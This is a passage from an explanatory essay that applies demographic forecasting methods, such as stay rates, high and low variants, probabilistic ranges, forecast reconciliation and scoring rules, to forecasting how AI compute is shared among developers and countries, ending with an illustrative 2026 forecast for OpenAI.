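Some of what happens after a change in the law is easier to forecast. For its latest short-term assumption, ONS used "stay rates", the share of people on each type of visa who are still in the country one year after arriving, two years after, and so on. Many departures follow from earlier arrivals. In 2025, 57 per cent of the non-EU citizens who left had originally come to study. In the next figures, for the year to June 2026, non-EU departures were broadly stable, while arrivals fell by more than 100,000. Net migration fell mainly because fewer people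 arrived, and government policy matters most for arrivals.

When forecasters can't put a believable probability on a policy or a war, they often use scenarios. Alongside its main projection, ONS publishes others that assume long-run net migration of 455,000, 105,000 and zero. The high and low figures come from a panel of experts whose central estimates for 2027 spanned a range of 465,000, more than twice the average estimate of 188,000. Some forecasters in effect stop trying to predict migration in the distant future. *Comparative Analysis of International Migration in Population Projections* finds that projections beyond 2050 assume net migration will gradually disappear.

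### What moves between AI holders

An origin–destination table lists where each move starts and ends. For AI, it needs separate rows for chips, rented capacity and staff, because they move in different ways and only some of them balance:

| What moves | Example | From | To | Does the gain equal the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Smuggling of Nvidia chips | Countries where dealers buy them | China | Yes |
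| Rented capacity | Lease of Colossus 1 | xAI | Anthropic | Yes, if each chip counts only for its user |
| Staff | Meta's recruitment of AI researchers | Other employers | Meta | Yes for the number of people, no for what they know |

New chips aren't in the table because they are additions to the stock, like births. But a baby is usually born in the country where its parents live, whereas a new chip goes to whoever ordered it. Because the stock is growing so quickly, new purchases have much of the effect on companies' shares of compute that migration has on countries' shares of population.

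Transfers of existing chips are small by comparison. Colossus 1, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, was only about 2 per cent of the compute added worldwide in 2025. But the transfer was large for the two companies involved. By Epoch AI's median estimates for the end of 2025, the lease alone would have raised the compute Anthropic was using by a quarter and cut xAI's by half, a larger proportional loss than Kuwait's population had in five years that included a war.

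The agreement also covers part of a second data centre, Colossus 2, and Anthropic will pay up to $15 billion a year for both. Epoch AI notes that this is more than Anthropic spent on all its compute in 2025, and suspects that the price includes a large premium. xAI plans to expand Colossus 2 to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, more than four times the size of the site it gave up. A forecaster who knew about the lease but not the expansion could conclude that xAI was giving up on competing in AI, even though it might end up with more compute than before.

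Such a forecaster could also have got the direction wrong. In 2024, xAI was renting compute from Oracle, but by 2026 it was renting out its own to a competitor. Its net flow had changed sign, as countries' net migration often did in the projections that the National Research Council examined.

Other companies both rent out compute and rent it from others. Google rents out a large part of its compute to cloud customers, including Anthropic and Meta, but it also rents capacity from SpaceX. If both flows grew by the same amount, Google would depend more on SpaceX but its net figure would not change, so Rogers's objection to net migration applies here too.

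### Chips that cross borders

A forecast for countries has to follow where chips go, and for China this depends heavily on American policy. In April 2025 the US government began requiring licences for sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits. In July it told Nvidia that it would grant them. In December, President Trump said that approved Chinese customers could also buy the much more powerful H200. A model fitted to past shipments would have needed to predict a ban and two relaxations within nine months.

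Smuggling makes even current holdings hard to measure. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. If each chip had about the computing power of one H100, the median would be less than 1 per cent of the 20 million H100-equivalents that chip makers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025, but about a seventh of what Epoch AI estimated Chinese companies owned then, before counting smuggled chips.

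Nvidia's sales figures already include smuggled chips, so overlooking smuggling doesn't change the world total. It does assign the chips to the wrong country, making that country's figure too high and China's too low. Britain's Office for National Statistics has a similar problem with people whose departures nobody recorded. Crofts explains that it assumes most of them left when their visas ended, although some may have stayed and others may have left on a different passport.

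Export controls can also lower the world total if factories have spare capacity, because nobody may make the chips that China would have bought.

### People and what they know

In 2025 Meta tried to catch up with the leading AI developers by recruiting top researchers, and Epoch AI recounts that Mark Zuckerberg offered them enormous pay packages. Apart from people who join the field from university or leave it, each researcher one employer gains is one another loses. Knowledge is partly transferred and partly copied, because the researcher takes expertise to the new employer while the old one keeps its code, its models and the colleagues who worked on them.

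Staff moves are nevertheless the flow that most resembles migration, because many individuals each decide whether to move. Suppose one laboratory has 2,000 researchers and another has 400, and each year 5 per cent of the staff at each leave for the other. In the first year, 100 people move to the smaller laboratory and 20 move back, so it gains 80. A forecaster who held that net gain constant would predict that the smaller laboratory would overtake the larger one in just over ten years and eventually empty it. If the leaving rates are held constant instead, the gain shrinks as the laboratories become closer in size, and reaches zero when each has 1,200 people.

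The rate at which researchers leave a company probably varies. They follow former colleagues, as Mexican migrants followed relatives, and sometimes a whole group leaves together, as when former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic. But with enough records, a forecaster could estimate how the rate changes with pay, past moves or a company's recent success.

### Which method for which flow

Leaving rates work best for staff, because hundreds of separate decisions average out. They work poorly for rented capacity, because a handful of contracts account for much of it. No sensible yearly rate would have predicted that xAI would lease out an entire data centre at once. A gravity model would do no better, since the sizes of the two companies are a poor guide to which of them has a spare data centre.

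For rentals, the nearest useful method is the stay rate. A forecaster could list the signed contracts, estimate when each block of chips will come into service, and work out how much capacity will return to its owner as contracts end. Signed contracts already contain a lot of information about the near future. Epoch AI reports that in April 2026 Anthropic signed agreements with Amazon and Google for several gigawatts of further capacity, including a target of one gigawatt of Amazon's chips during the year. Contracts not yet signed are like next year's arrivals in Britain, and forecasters will predict them much less well.

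For chips crossing borders under export controls, forecasters need scenarios, such as the current rules continuing, the US government tightening them, or the government lifting most of them. They could then use a simple rule to project the flow within each scenario.

Azose and Raftery's model may be a reasonable starting point for forecasting companies' net rentals over several years, because it allows a sudden surge to fade. But each company would need enough history to show what is normal for it. Azose and Raftery had twelve observations for each country, while Epoch AI has year-end estimates for five developers for three years, with gaps. And with OpenAI's compute quadrupling each year, net rentals may have no normal level to return to.

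### The data a test would need

The UN often estimates a country's net migration as the population change that births and deaths don't account for. This method won't work for AI compute yet, because the estimates of each holder's total are too uncertain. Epoch AI's 90 per cent range for Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025 spans almost three times the capacity of Colossus 1. A researcher who had only the yearly totals could not have detected the Colossus 1 lease, which outsiders know about because the deal became public.

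A test would therefore need a record of the transfers themselves. For each lease, the record would have to include the owner, the user, the capacity in H100-equivalents, the date the chips became available and the date the contract ends. It would also need the date the lease became public, because a fair test can't let a forecast use later news. For staff, it would need the number of researchers who moved between each pair of companies each year, preferably with their seniority.

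Researchers could then compare three forecasts of how much compute each company will be using a year later. The first would assume no new transfers, the second would include only signed contracts, and the third would add expert judgement about future deals. Researchers should score direction and size separately, as the National Research Council did in its evaluation. Ten companies form 90 possible pairs of lender and borrower, but most pairs involve no lending. A method that predicts zero for every pair could therefore look accurate even if it missed the one important lease.

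Forecasts of chip flows between countries would be the hardest to test, because sales records show who bought a chip but not where it is running. Customs investigations and data centre inspections could provide some of the missing evidence, but smugglers have an incentive to hide the rest.

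## Stating uncertainty: from high and low variants to a split forecast for AI

A forecaster who expects OpenAI to have 4 million H100-equivalents in a year's time should also say whether 3 million or 7 million would be a surprise. For decades, demographers usually dealt with this problem by publishing a high and a low variant beside the main projection, and many statistical agencies still do. Keilman and Mazzuco's *Introduction* (2020) to their book on forecasting gives the example of Norway, whose 2018 projections put the population in 2060 at 6.5 million, with a low variant of 5.8 million and a high variant of 7.8 million. Nobody knows whether the chance of ending up between the two variants is 30, 60 or 90 per cent.

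### High and low variants

Forecasters make variants by choosing a high and a low path for births, deaths and migration, and then deciding which paths to combine. The combination determines which results look uncertain. The National Research Council's *The Uncertainty of Population Forecasts* (2000) compares the combinations used by two US agencies. The Census Bureau's highest series combined high fertility with low mortality and high immigration, which gave a wide range for the size of the population. The Social Security Administration combined high fertility with high mortality and high immigration, because more workers and fewer pensioners make pensions cheaper. That gave a wide range for the ratio of pensioners to workers but a narrow one for the size of the population.

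A planner who used the wrong set of variants would be badly misled. In the Census Bureau's 1992 projections for 2050, the high and low figures differed from the middle one by 26 per cent for people of working age and 27 per cent for people over 65. But the ratio of the two groups varied by only 3 per cent, because both groups were large in the high variant and small in the low one.

World totals have a similar problem. The UN made its high variant for the world by adding up the high variants for all countries, as if every country's forecast would turn out too low at once. Suppose a forecaster expects each of 100 countries to have 10 million people, and is 95 per cent sure that each forecast is within a million of the true figure. Adding up the low variants and then the high variants gives a world range of 900 million to 1.1 billion. If the errors are unrelated, the correct 95 per cent range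 is only 990 million to 1.01 billion. If the errors of any two countries have a correlation of 0.1, the range is 967 million to 1.033 billion, more than three times as wide.

### Ranges from past errors

In the early 1980s, the demographers Nathan Keyfitz and Michael Stoto based ranges for population forecasts on how wrong earlier forecasts had been. Keyfitz argued that demographers weren't to blame for wrongly forecasting the population 20 years ahead, but had a duty to warn people how large the error was likely to be.

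Stoto's *The Accuracy of Population Projections* measured errors in a way that didn't depend on a country's size or the length of the projection. The distribution of these errors was fairly stable across a sample of US Census Bureau and UN projections, so Stoto used it to put a range around forecasts of the US population up to 2000. Errors in the annual growth rate can be used to set such a range. If past forecasts of a country's growth typically missed by 0.3 percentage points a year, the error grows to about 6 per cent over 20 years. A 20-year forecast of 100 million would have about a two-thirds chance of being within 6 million of the outcome.

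The National Research Council's *Estimating Expected Errors from Past Errors* (2000) extended this approach to the whole world, using errors in UN projections that started between 1970 and 1990. It allowed for three kinds of error. Unpredictable shocks in single years, such as a famine, add variance in proportion to the forecast's length. If the forecaster misjudges the growth rate at the start, the variance grows with the square of the forecast's length. If the growth rate drifts from the assumed path, the variance grows with the cube.

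The researchers simulated 10,000 futures and compared the resulting ranges with the UN's variants. The table gives the distance from the bottom to the top of each range, as a percentage of the middle projection, for projections 50 years ahead:

| | UN low to high variant | 95 per cent range from past errors |
|---|---|---|
| 13 large countries (median) | 31% | 73% |
| 10 regions (median) | 32% | 45% |
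| World | 32% | 22% |

The range between the UN's high and low variants was about equally wide at every level, so it greatly understated the uncertainty for countries and overstated it for the world, where country errors partly cancel.

How much the errors cancel depends on how correlated they are between regions, which is hard to measure. In UN projections since 1970, the median correlation between errors for different regions was 0.08, but in those from 1950 to 1965 it was 0.29. The National Research Council calculated that a correlation of 0.1 would widen the world range by 25 to 30 per cent compared with no correlation, and one of 0.2 would widen it by about 50 per cent. It had too little data to distinguish 0.1 from zero. Allowing for a correlation of 0.1, it put the world's population in 2050 at between 7.9 and 10.9 billion.

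A calm period also makes ranges based on past errors too narrow. When the 95 per cent range for the US population 50 years ahead was based on errors since 1970, its top was 15 per cent above the middle. Lee and Tuljapurkar, who used data from the whole twentieth century, including the baby boom, put it 37 per cent above. The National Research Council therefore gave each country's own record a weight of 85 per cent and its region's average a weight of 15 per cent, but this raised the US figure only to about 20 per cent.

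### Experts and simulated futures

IIASA instead asked experts for high and low values of fertility, mortality and migration in 13 regions, meant to cover about 90 per cent of possible futures, and drew simulated futures from those ranges. This works where records are poor, but experts are often overconfident. IIASA also assumed that a region with unexpectedly high fertility in one year would have it in every year. Its 95 per cent range for 2050 was 8.1 to 11.9 billion, higher and wider than the National Research Council's.

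Statistics Netherlands became the first official agency to publish probabilistic population forecasts in the late 1990s, and New Zealand and Italy followed. In 2014 the UN issued the first official probabilistic projections for every country. Its forecasters repeatedly sample a possible path for each country's birth rate from the fertility model described earlier, do the same for death rates, and run the results through the cohort-component method.

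A forecaster gets a world range from such simulations by adding up the countries' populations within each simulated future and then finding the range of the totals. The world total is very high only in futures where many countries have high populations together. If the model leaves out a reason for birth rates to rise or fall everywhere at once, it will produce too few of these futures and the world range will be too narrow.

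### How often the ranges were right

If forecasters say a range has an 80 per cent chance of containing the outcome, it should contain it about 80 per cent of the time. The UN never attached a probability to its old high and low variants, but the National Research Council checked how often outcomes between 1965 and 1995 fell between them. For the world, 70 per cent did, with about half doing so in projections 5 or 10 years ahead and almost all in longer ones. For regions, under 20 per cent did at 5 years and about 40 per cent at 20 years or more.

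The method that the UN later adopted did much better in a test by Adrian Raftery and colleagues. They fitted it to data for 159 countries from 1950 to 1990 and predicted the following 20 years. Their 80 and 95 per cent ranges contained close to 80 and 95 per cent of the outcomes. This is encouraging, but the evidence is weaker than the number of countries might suggest. The outcomes are not independent, as Keilman and Mazzuco point out, because whatever lowers fertility in one country may lower it in its neighbours too. Raftery and colleagues also designed the method after the test period had ended, so they may have known what it needed to predict.

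Checking forecasts that were published before the outcome is a stricter test. Keilman and Mazzuco knew of only one such evaluation of probabilistic population forecasts. The National Research Council's ranges from 2000 now allow a rough second one. Interpolating between its figures for 2010 and 2030 gives a 95 per cent range of about 7.2 to 8.2 billion for world population in 2023, with a middle value of 7.7 billion. The UN now puts the population that year at 8.09 billion, inside the range but close to the top. Over similar forecast lengths, the gap between the UN's old high and low variants for the world was about as wide as this range, so the check can't show which method was better.

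Ranges also show how long a forecast stays useful. Tom Wilson and colleagues define a forecast's "shelf life" as the number of years for which its 80 per cent range stays within 10 per cent of the central figure. They suggest a shelf life of 8 years for an Australian area with 10,000 people and 14 years for one with 150,000.

### Making the parts add up

Suppose one team forecasts the compute of two companies and of everyone else, and another team forecasts the world total. Their figures probably won't agree. The forecaster can keep the parts and add them up, keep the total and scale the parts to fit it, or adjust everything. Statisticians call the last approach forecast reconciliation. Here is an invented example, in millions of H100-equivalents:

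| | Original forecast | Typical error | Building up | Dividing the total | Reconciling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 5 | 1 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 4.8 |
| Company B | 3 | 1 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| Everyone else | 14 | 2 | 14.0 | 12.7 | 13.2 |
| World | 20 | 2 | 22.0 | 20.0 | 20.8 |

The parts add up to 22 million, 2 million more than the forecast of the total. Reconciliation closes this gap by changing the least certain figures most:

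change in a figure = gap × its squared error ÷ sum of all the squared errors

The squared errors are 1, 1, 4 and 4, which add up to 10, so the forecasts for A and B each fall by a tenth of the gap, or 0.2 million. The forecast for everyone else falls by four tenths, or 0.8 million, and the world total rises by the same amount. This formula assumes that the errors are unrelated. If the forecasts for A and B are likely to be too high together, the correct adjustments are different.

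Building up a total from forecasts for each holder makes good use of knowledge about them, such as signed contracts and data centres under construction. But any mistake shared by all the forecasts carries into the total, and the total can exceed the number of chips that factories can make. Dividing a total among holders avoids the second problem. AI 2027 does this, with a total based on bottlenecks in the supply chain. But an error in the total changes every company's forecast by the same proportion, including those for companies whose plans are well known.

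Reconciliation uses both kinds of evidence, so it should be more accurate than using either alone when the forecaster knows how large the errors usually are. Demographers can estimate this from decades of past errors, but a forecaster of AI compute would have to guess the values in the "typical error" column.

### An illustrative forecast for the end of 2026

The following calculation illustrates the method, with some inputs chosen for simplicity. It forecasts OpenAI's compute in December 2026, one year after Epoch AI's latest estimates. If T is the world's working compute and s is OpenAI's share of it, then OpenAI's compute is C = T × s.

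The calculation starts from Epoch AI's reference figure of 16 million H100-equivalents in service worldwide. By the median estimates, OpenAI was using 10.9 per cent of this, Google DeepMind 9.9, Anthropic 7.4, Meta Superintelligence Labs 6.2 and SpaceXAI 3.8. Everyone else had the remaining share, about 62 per cent.

For growth in the total, it treats Epoch AI's expectation of a doubling or tripling in a year as a 90 per cent range, although Epoch AI gave no probability. The middle of this range on a logarithmic scale is 2.45-fold, which would put world compute at the end of 2026 at 39 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 32 to 48 million.

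The forecast depends on which past data it uses. Epoch AI has estimated that total capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, but its longer series, which covers only Nvidia's chips, gives 2.3-fold a year since 2019. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of Epoch AI's data, gives a 90 per cent range of 2.7 to 4.1 for the 3.3-fold trend. That range describes uncertainty about the past average rate. A forecast for a single year needs a wider range, because any year can differ from the average. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, just below the trend's range.

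Shares are harder to model because they must always add up to 100 per cent. If each one changed at random, the total would soon be wrong and a small share could become negative. A standard solution is to work with each developer's ratio to everyone else. OpenAI's 1.74 million H100-equivalents were 0.177 times the 9.87 million that belonged to neither OpenAI nor the other four developers. Each year the logarithm of this ratio takes a random step:

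next log ratio = current log ratio + random step

share = developer's ratio ÷ (1 + sum of the five developers' ratios)

If OpenAI's step is +0.25 and the other ratios stay the same, its ratio rises by 28 per cent to 0.227. Its share rises to 13.6 per cent, and all the other shares shrink a little.

In the illustration, the steps have an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.25, and each developer's step is independent of the others'. If the world's working compute tripled in 2025, Epoch AI's median estimates imply that the increases in the five log ratios had a standard deviation of 0.23, so 0.25 is a reasonable guess.

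Taking logarithms turns the product T × s into a sum, so the variances (squared standard deviations) can be added:

Var(log C) = Var(log T) + Var(log s) + 2Cov(log T, log s)

The growth range gives log T a standard deviation of 0.123 and a variance of 0.015. The steps taken by OpenAI and its rivals give log s a variance of about 0.051. If surprises in the total and the share are unrelated, the covariance is zero, so the variance of log C is 0.066. About 77 per cent of that variance comes from OpenAI's share and 23 per cent from the total.

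The central forecast for OpenAI is 4.3 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 2.8 to 6.5 million. The top of the range is 2.3 times the bottom, compared with 1.5 times for the world total.

This matches the pattern in population forecasts, but only because of the inputs. If the typical step in shares were 0.14 instead of 0.25, the total and the share would contribute equally.

The range also depends on the assumption that shares have no trend. Epoch AI reports that some outside analysts expect OpenAI and Anthropic each to have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, and it thinks this suggests that their compute will grow about fourfold. That would give OpenAI about 7 million H100-equivalents, above the top of the range. A forecaster who finds those analysts convincing should give OpenAI's share an upward trend.

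The calculation has also treated the starting figures as certain. Epoch AI's range for OpenAI in December 2025 implies a variance of about 0.029, almost twice the variance from a year of world growth. Including this variance widens OpenAI's forecast range to between 2.6 and 7.1 million.

Uncertainty about the world's starting stock, by contrast, makes the covariance between the world total and OpenAI's share negative. If chips take six months to enter service, the world had only 12 million H100-equivalents working, and OpenAI's share was 14.5 per cent. OpenAI's starting compute is the same, because the lower total and the higher share cancel exactly.

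### When a developer's success raises the total

Errors in the forecasts of total AI compute and of OpenAI's share could also be correlated. If demand for ChatGPT is stronger than expected and chip makers can fill the extra orders, OpenAI's share and the world total will both be higher than forecast.

The direct effect is modest because OpenAI uses only about a ninth of the world's compute. If its compute turned out 25 per cent higher than expected and nobody else bought fewer chips, the world total would rise by less than 3 per cent. With steps of the size in the illustration, this implies a correlation of about 0.2. It could be higher if OpenAI's success led its rivals to order more as well. The results for three correlations are:

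| Correlation between surprises in total and share | Variance from total | Variance from share | Twice the covariance | Variance of log C | OpenAI's 90 per cent range, millions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.015 | 0.051 | 0 | 0.066 | 2.8–6.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.015 | 0.051 | 0.011 | 0.077 | 2.7–6.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.015 | 0.051 | 0.028 | 0.094 | 2.6–7.1 |

If total compute and OpenAI's share of it have a correlation of 0.5, about 30 per cent of the variance in the forecast of OpenAI's compute comes from the two varying together. A forecaster who forecast them separately and multiplied the results as if they were unrelated would leave out that variance and be too confident about OpenAI's compute.

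Another company's success has the opposite effect. If Google unexpectedly built many more chips for search and advertising, the world total would rise and OpenAI's share would fall.

### Looking further ahead

Over several years, the total can become the larger source of uncertainty. The random steps in shares are independent from year to year, so they partly cancel, and the variance of their sum grows in proportion to time. But the total's growth rate may stay high or low for years. After four years, compute will be 16 times as large if it doubles every year and 81 times as large if it triples every year.

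When an error in the growth rate persists like this, the variance grows with the square of the time, as in the second kind of error that the National Research Council modelled. The total's variance would overtake the share's after a little more than three years, and after four years it would be 0.24, compared with about 0.20 for the share. This is less of a problem for world population, because a persistent error of a few tenths of a percentage point in its growth rate takes decades to matter. However, shares of compute may also have persistent trends, in which case their variance would grow just as quickly.

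Forecasts of compute have a shorter shelf life than forecasts of population. By Wilson's standard, the illustration's forecast of world compute would last about seven months and its forecast for OpenAI little more than one month, even if the starting figures were certain.

### Scoring total, shape and identity

A single error figure for each company combines mistakes about the total with mistakes about the company's share. Suppose a forecaster expects a world total of 40 million H100-equivalents, with 20 per cent for Company A and 10 per cent for Company B. The total turns out to be 50 million, with 10 per cent for A and 20 per cent for B. The forecast for A is 60 per cent too high and the one for B is 60 per cent too low. But the total was only 20 per cent too low, and the forecaster correctly expected the leading company to have twice the share of the next, so the one large mistake was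 about which company would lead.

For the total, a forecaster can use the percentage error together with a score for the range. Keilman and Mazzuco describe scoring rules that compare a forecast distribution with the outcome. One common rule for a 90 per cent range is

score = width of the range + 20 × distance by which the outcome missed it

Lower scores are better, and for compute it makes sense to measure both terms in logarithms. The rule penalises vague forecasts as well as overconfident ones. It also works for one company's compute. If OpenAI turned out to have 7 million H100-equivalents, the range of 2.8 to 6.5 million would score about 2.3 and the range of 2.6 to 7.1 million about 1.0. If OpenAI had 4.5 million, the narrower range would score better, at about 0.85 compared with 1.0.

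To score shape, the forecaster should sort the predicted and actual shares from largest to smallest before comparing them, so that swapping two names makes no difference. A simpler measure is the combined share of the largest few holders, such as the 71 per cent that Epoch AI gives for the five hyperscalers. This measure should use whichever companies are largest on the target date, because fixing the names in advance would make the score test identity as well.

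A forecast of who will lead should give each candidate a probability. In the illustration, if the starting medians are correct, OpenAI has about a 56 per cent chance of being the largest of the five users at the end of 2026, DeepMind 36 per cent, Anthropic 7 per cent and Meta 2 per cent. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between these probabilities and the outcome, which counts as 1 for the actual leader and 0 for the others. The forecast would score 0.33 if OpenAI led and 1.31 if Anthropic did. Giving all five an equal chance would score 0.8 whoever led, and naming OpenAI with certainty would score 0 if it led and 2 if it did not.

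If Epoch AI's ranges for two developers still overlap after the target date, it may be unclear which one led. Scorers could then average the Brier score over the possible leaders, weighted by how likely each is to have been first. Otherwise the score would depend on a median that Epoch AI may later revise.

### What three or four years of data can't provide

The arithmetic works with any amount of data, but the estimates that go into it can't be made reliably from very little. Epoch AI has year-end figures for three years for OpenAI, which give two yearly changes, and only one yearly change for each of the other four developers.

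Even with three changes, the typical size of a step would be very uncertain. If the estimate from them were 0.25, a standard 95 per cent range for the true value would run from 0.14 to 0.93. At the bottom of that range, uncertainty about the total would contribute as much to the one-year uncertainty about OpenAI's compute as uncertainty about its share, while at the top it would contribute very little.

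Pooling the five developers helps less than it seems to, because errors in the estimates also make shares appear to move. Epoch AI's range for DeepMind at the end of 2024 runs from 214,000 to 775,000 H100-equivalents. If the errors in the 2024 and 2025 estimates were unrelated, they alone would typically make the five developers' log changes differ by about 0.36, more than the observed 0.23. The data are therefore consistent with all five having grown at the same rate. Epoch AI's errors for a given developer probably persist from year to year, which would cancel some of this false movement, but nobody knows how much.

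Three yearly changes are too few to estimate the correlation between the total and the shares, because the correlation would have to exceed 0.99 before chance became an unlikely explanation. Correlations between developers' errors, which are needed for reconciliation, are no easier to estimate. A forecaster has to choose these values by judgement and show how the results change with them, as in the table for OpenAI.

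Three years of outcomes are also too few to test whether forecast ranges contain the right share of outcomes. Correct 90 per cent ranges for the total have a 73 per cent chance of containing all three outcomes, but ranges that warrant only 50 per cent confidence still have a 12.5 per cent chance of doing so. Including results for five developers would add 15 outcomes, but they aren't independent.

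Quarterly figures provide more data on the total. According to Epoch AI, the capacity added each quarter was growing roughly sixfold a year in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Signs of a further slowdown aren't statistically significant and may reflect a pause between generations of chips. A forecaster has to decide whether the 2023 surge, which followed ChatGPT's release, could happen again. Leaving 2023 out gives a narrow range that another surge would exceed, much as American population forecasts based on the years since 1970 left little room for another baby boom.
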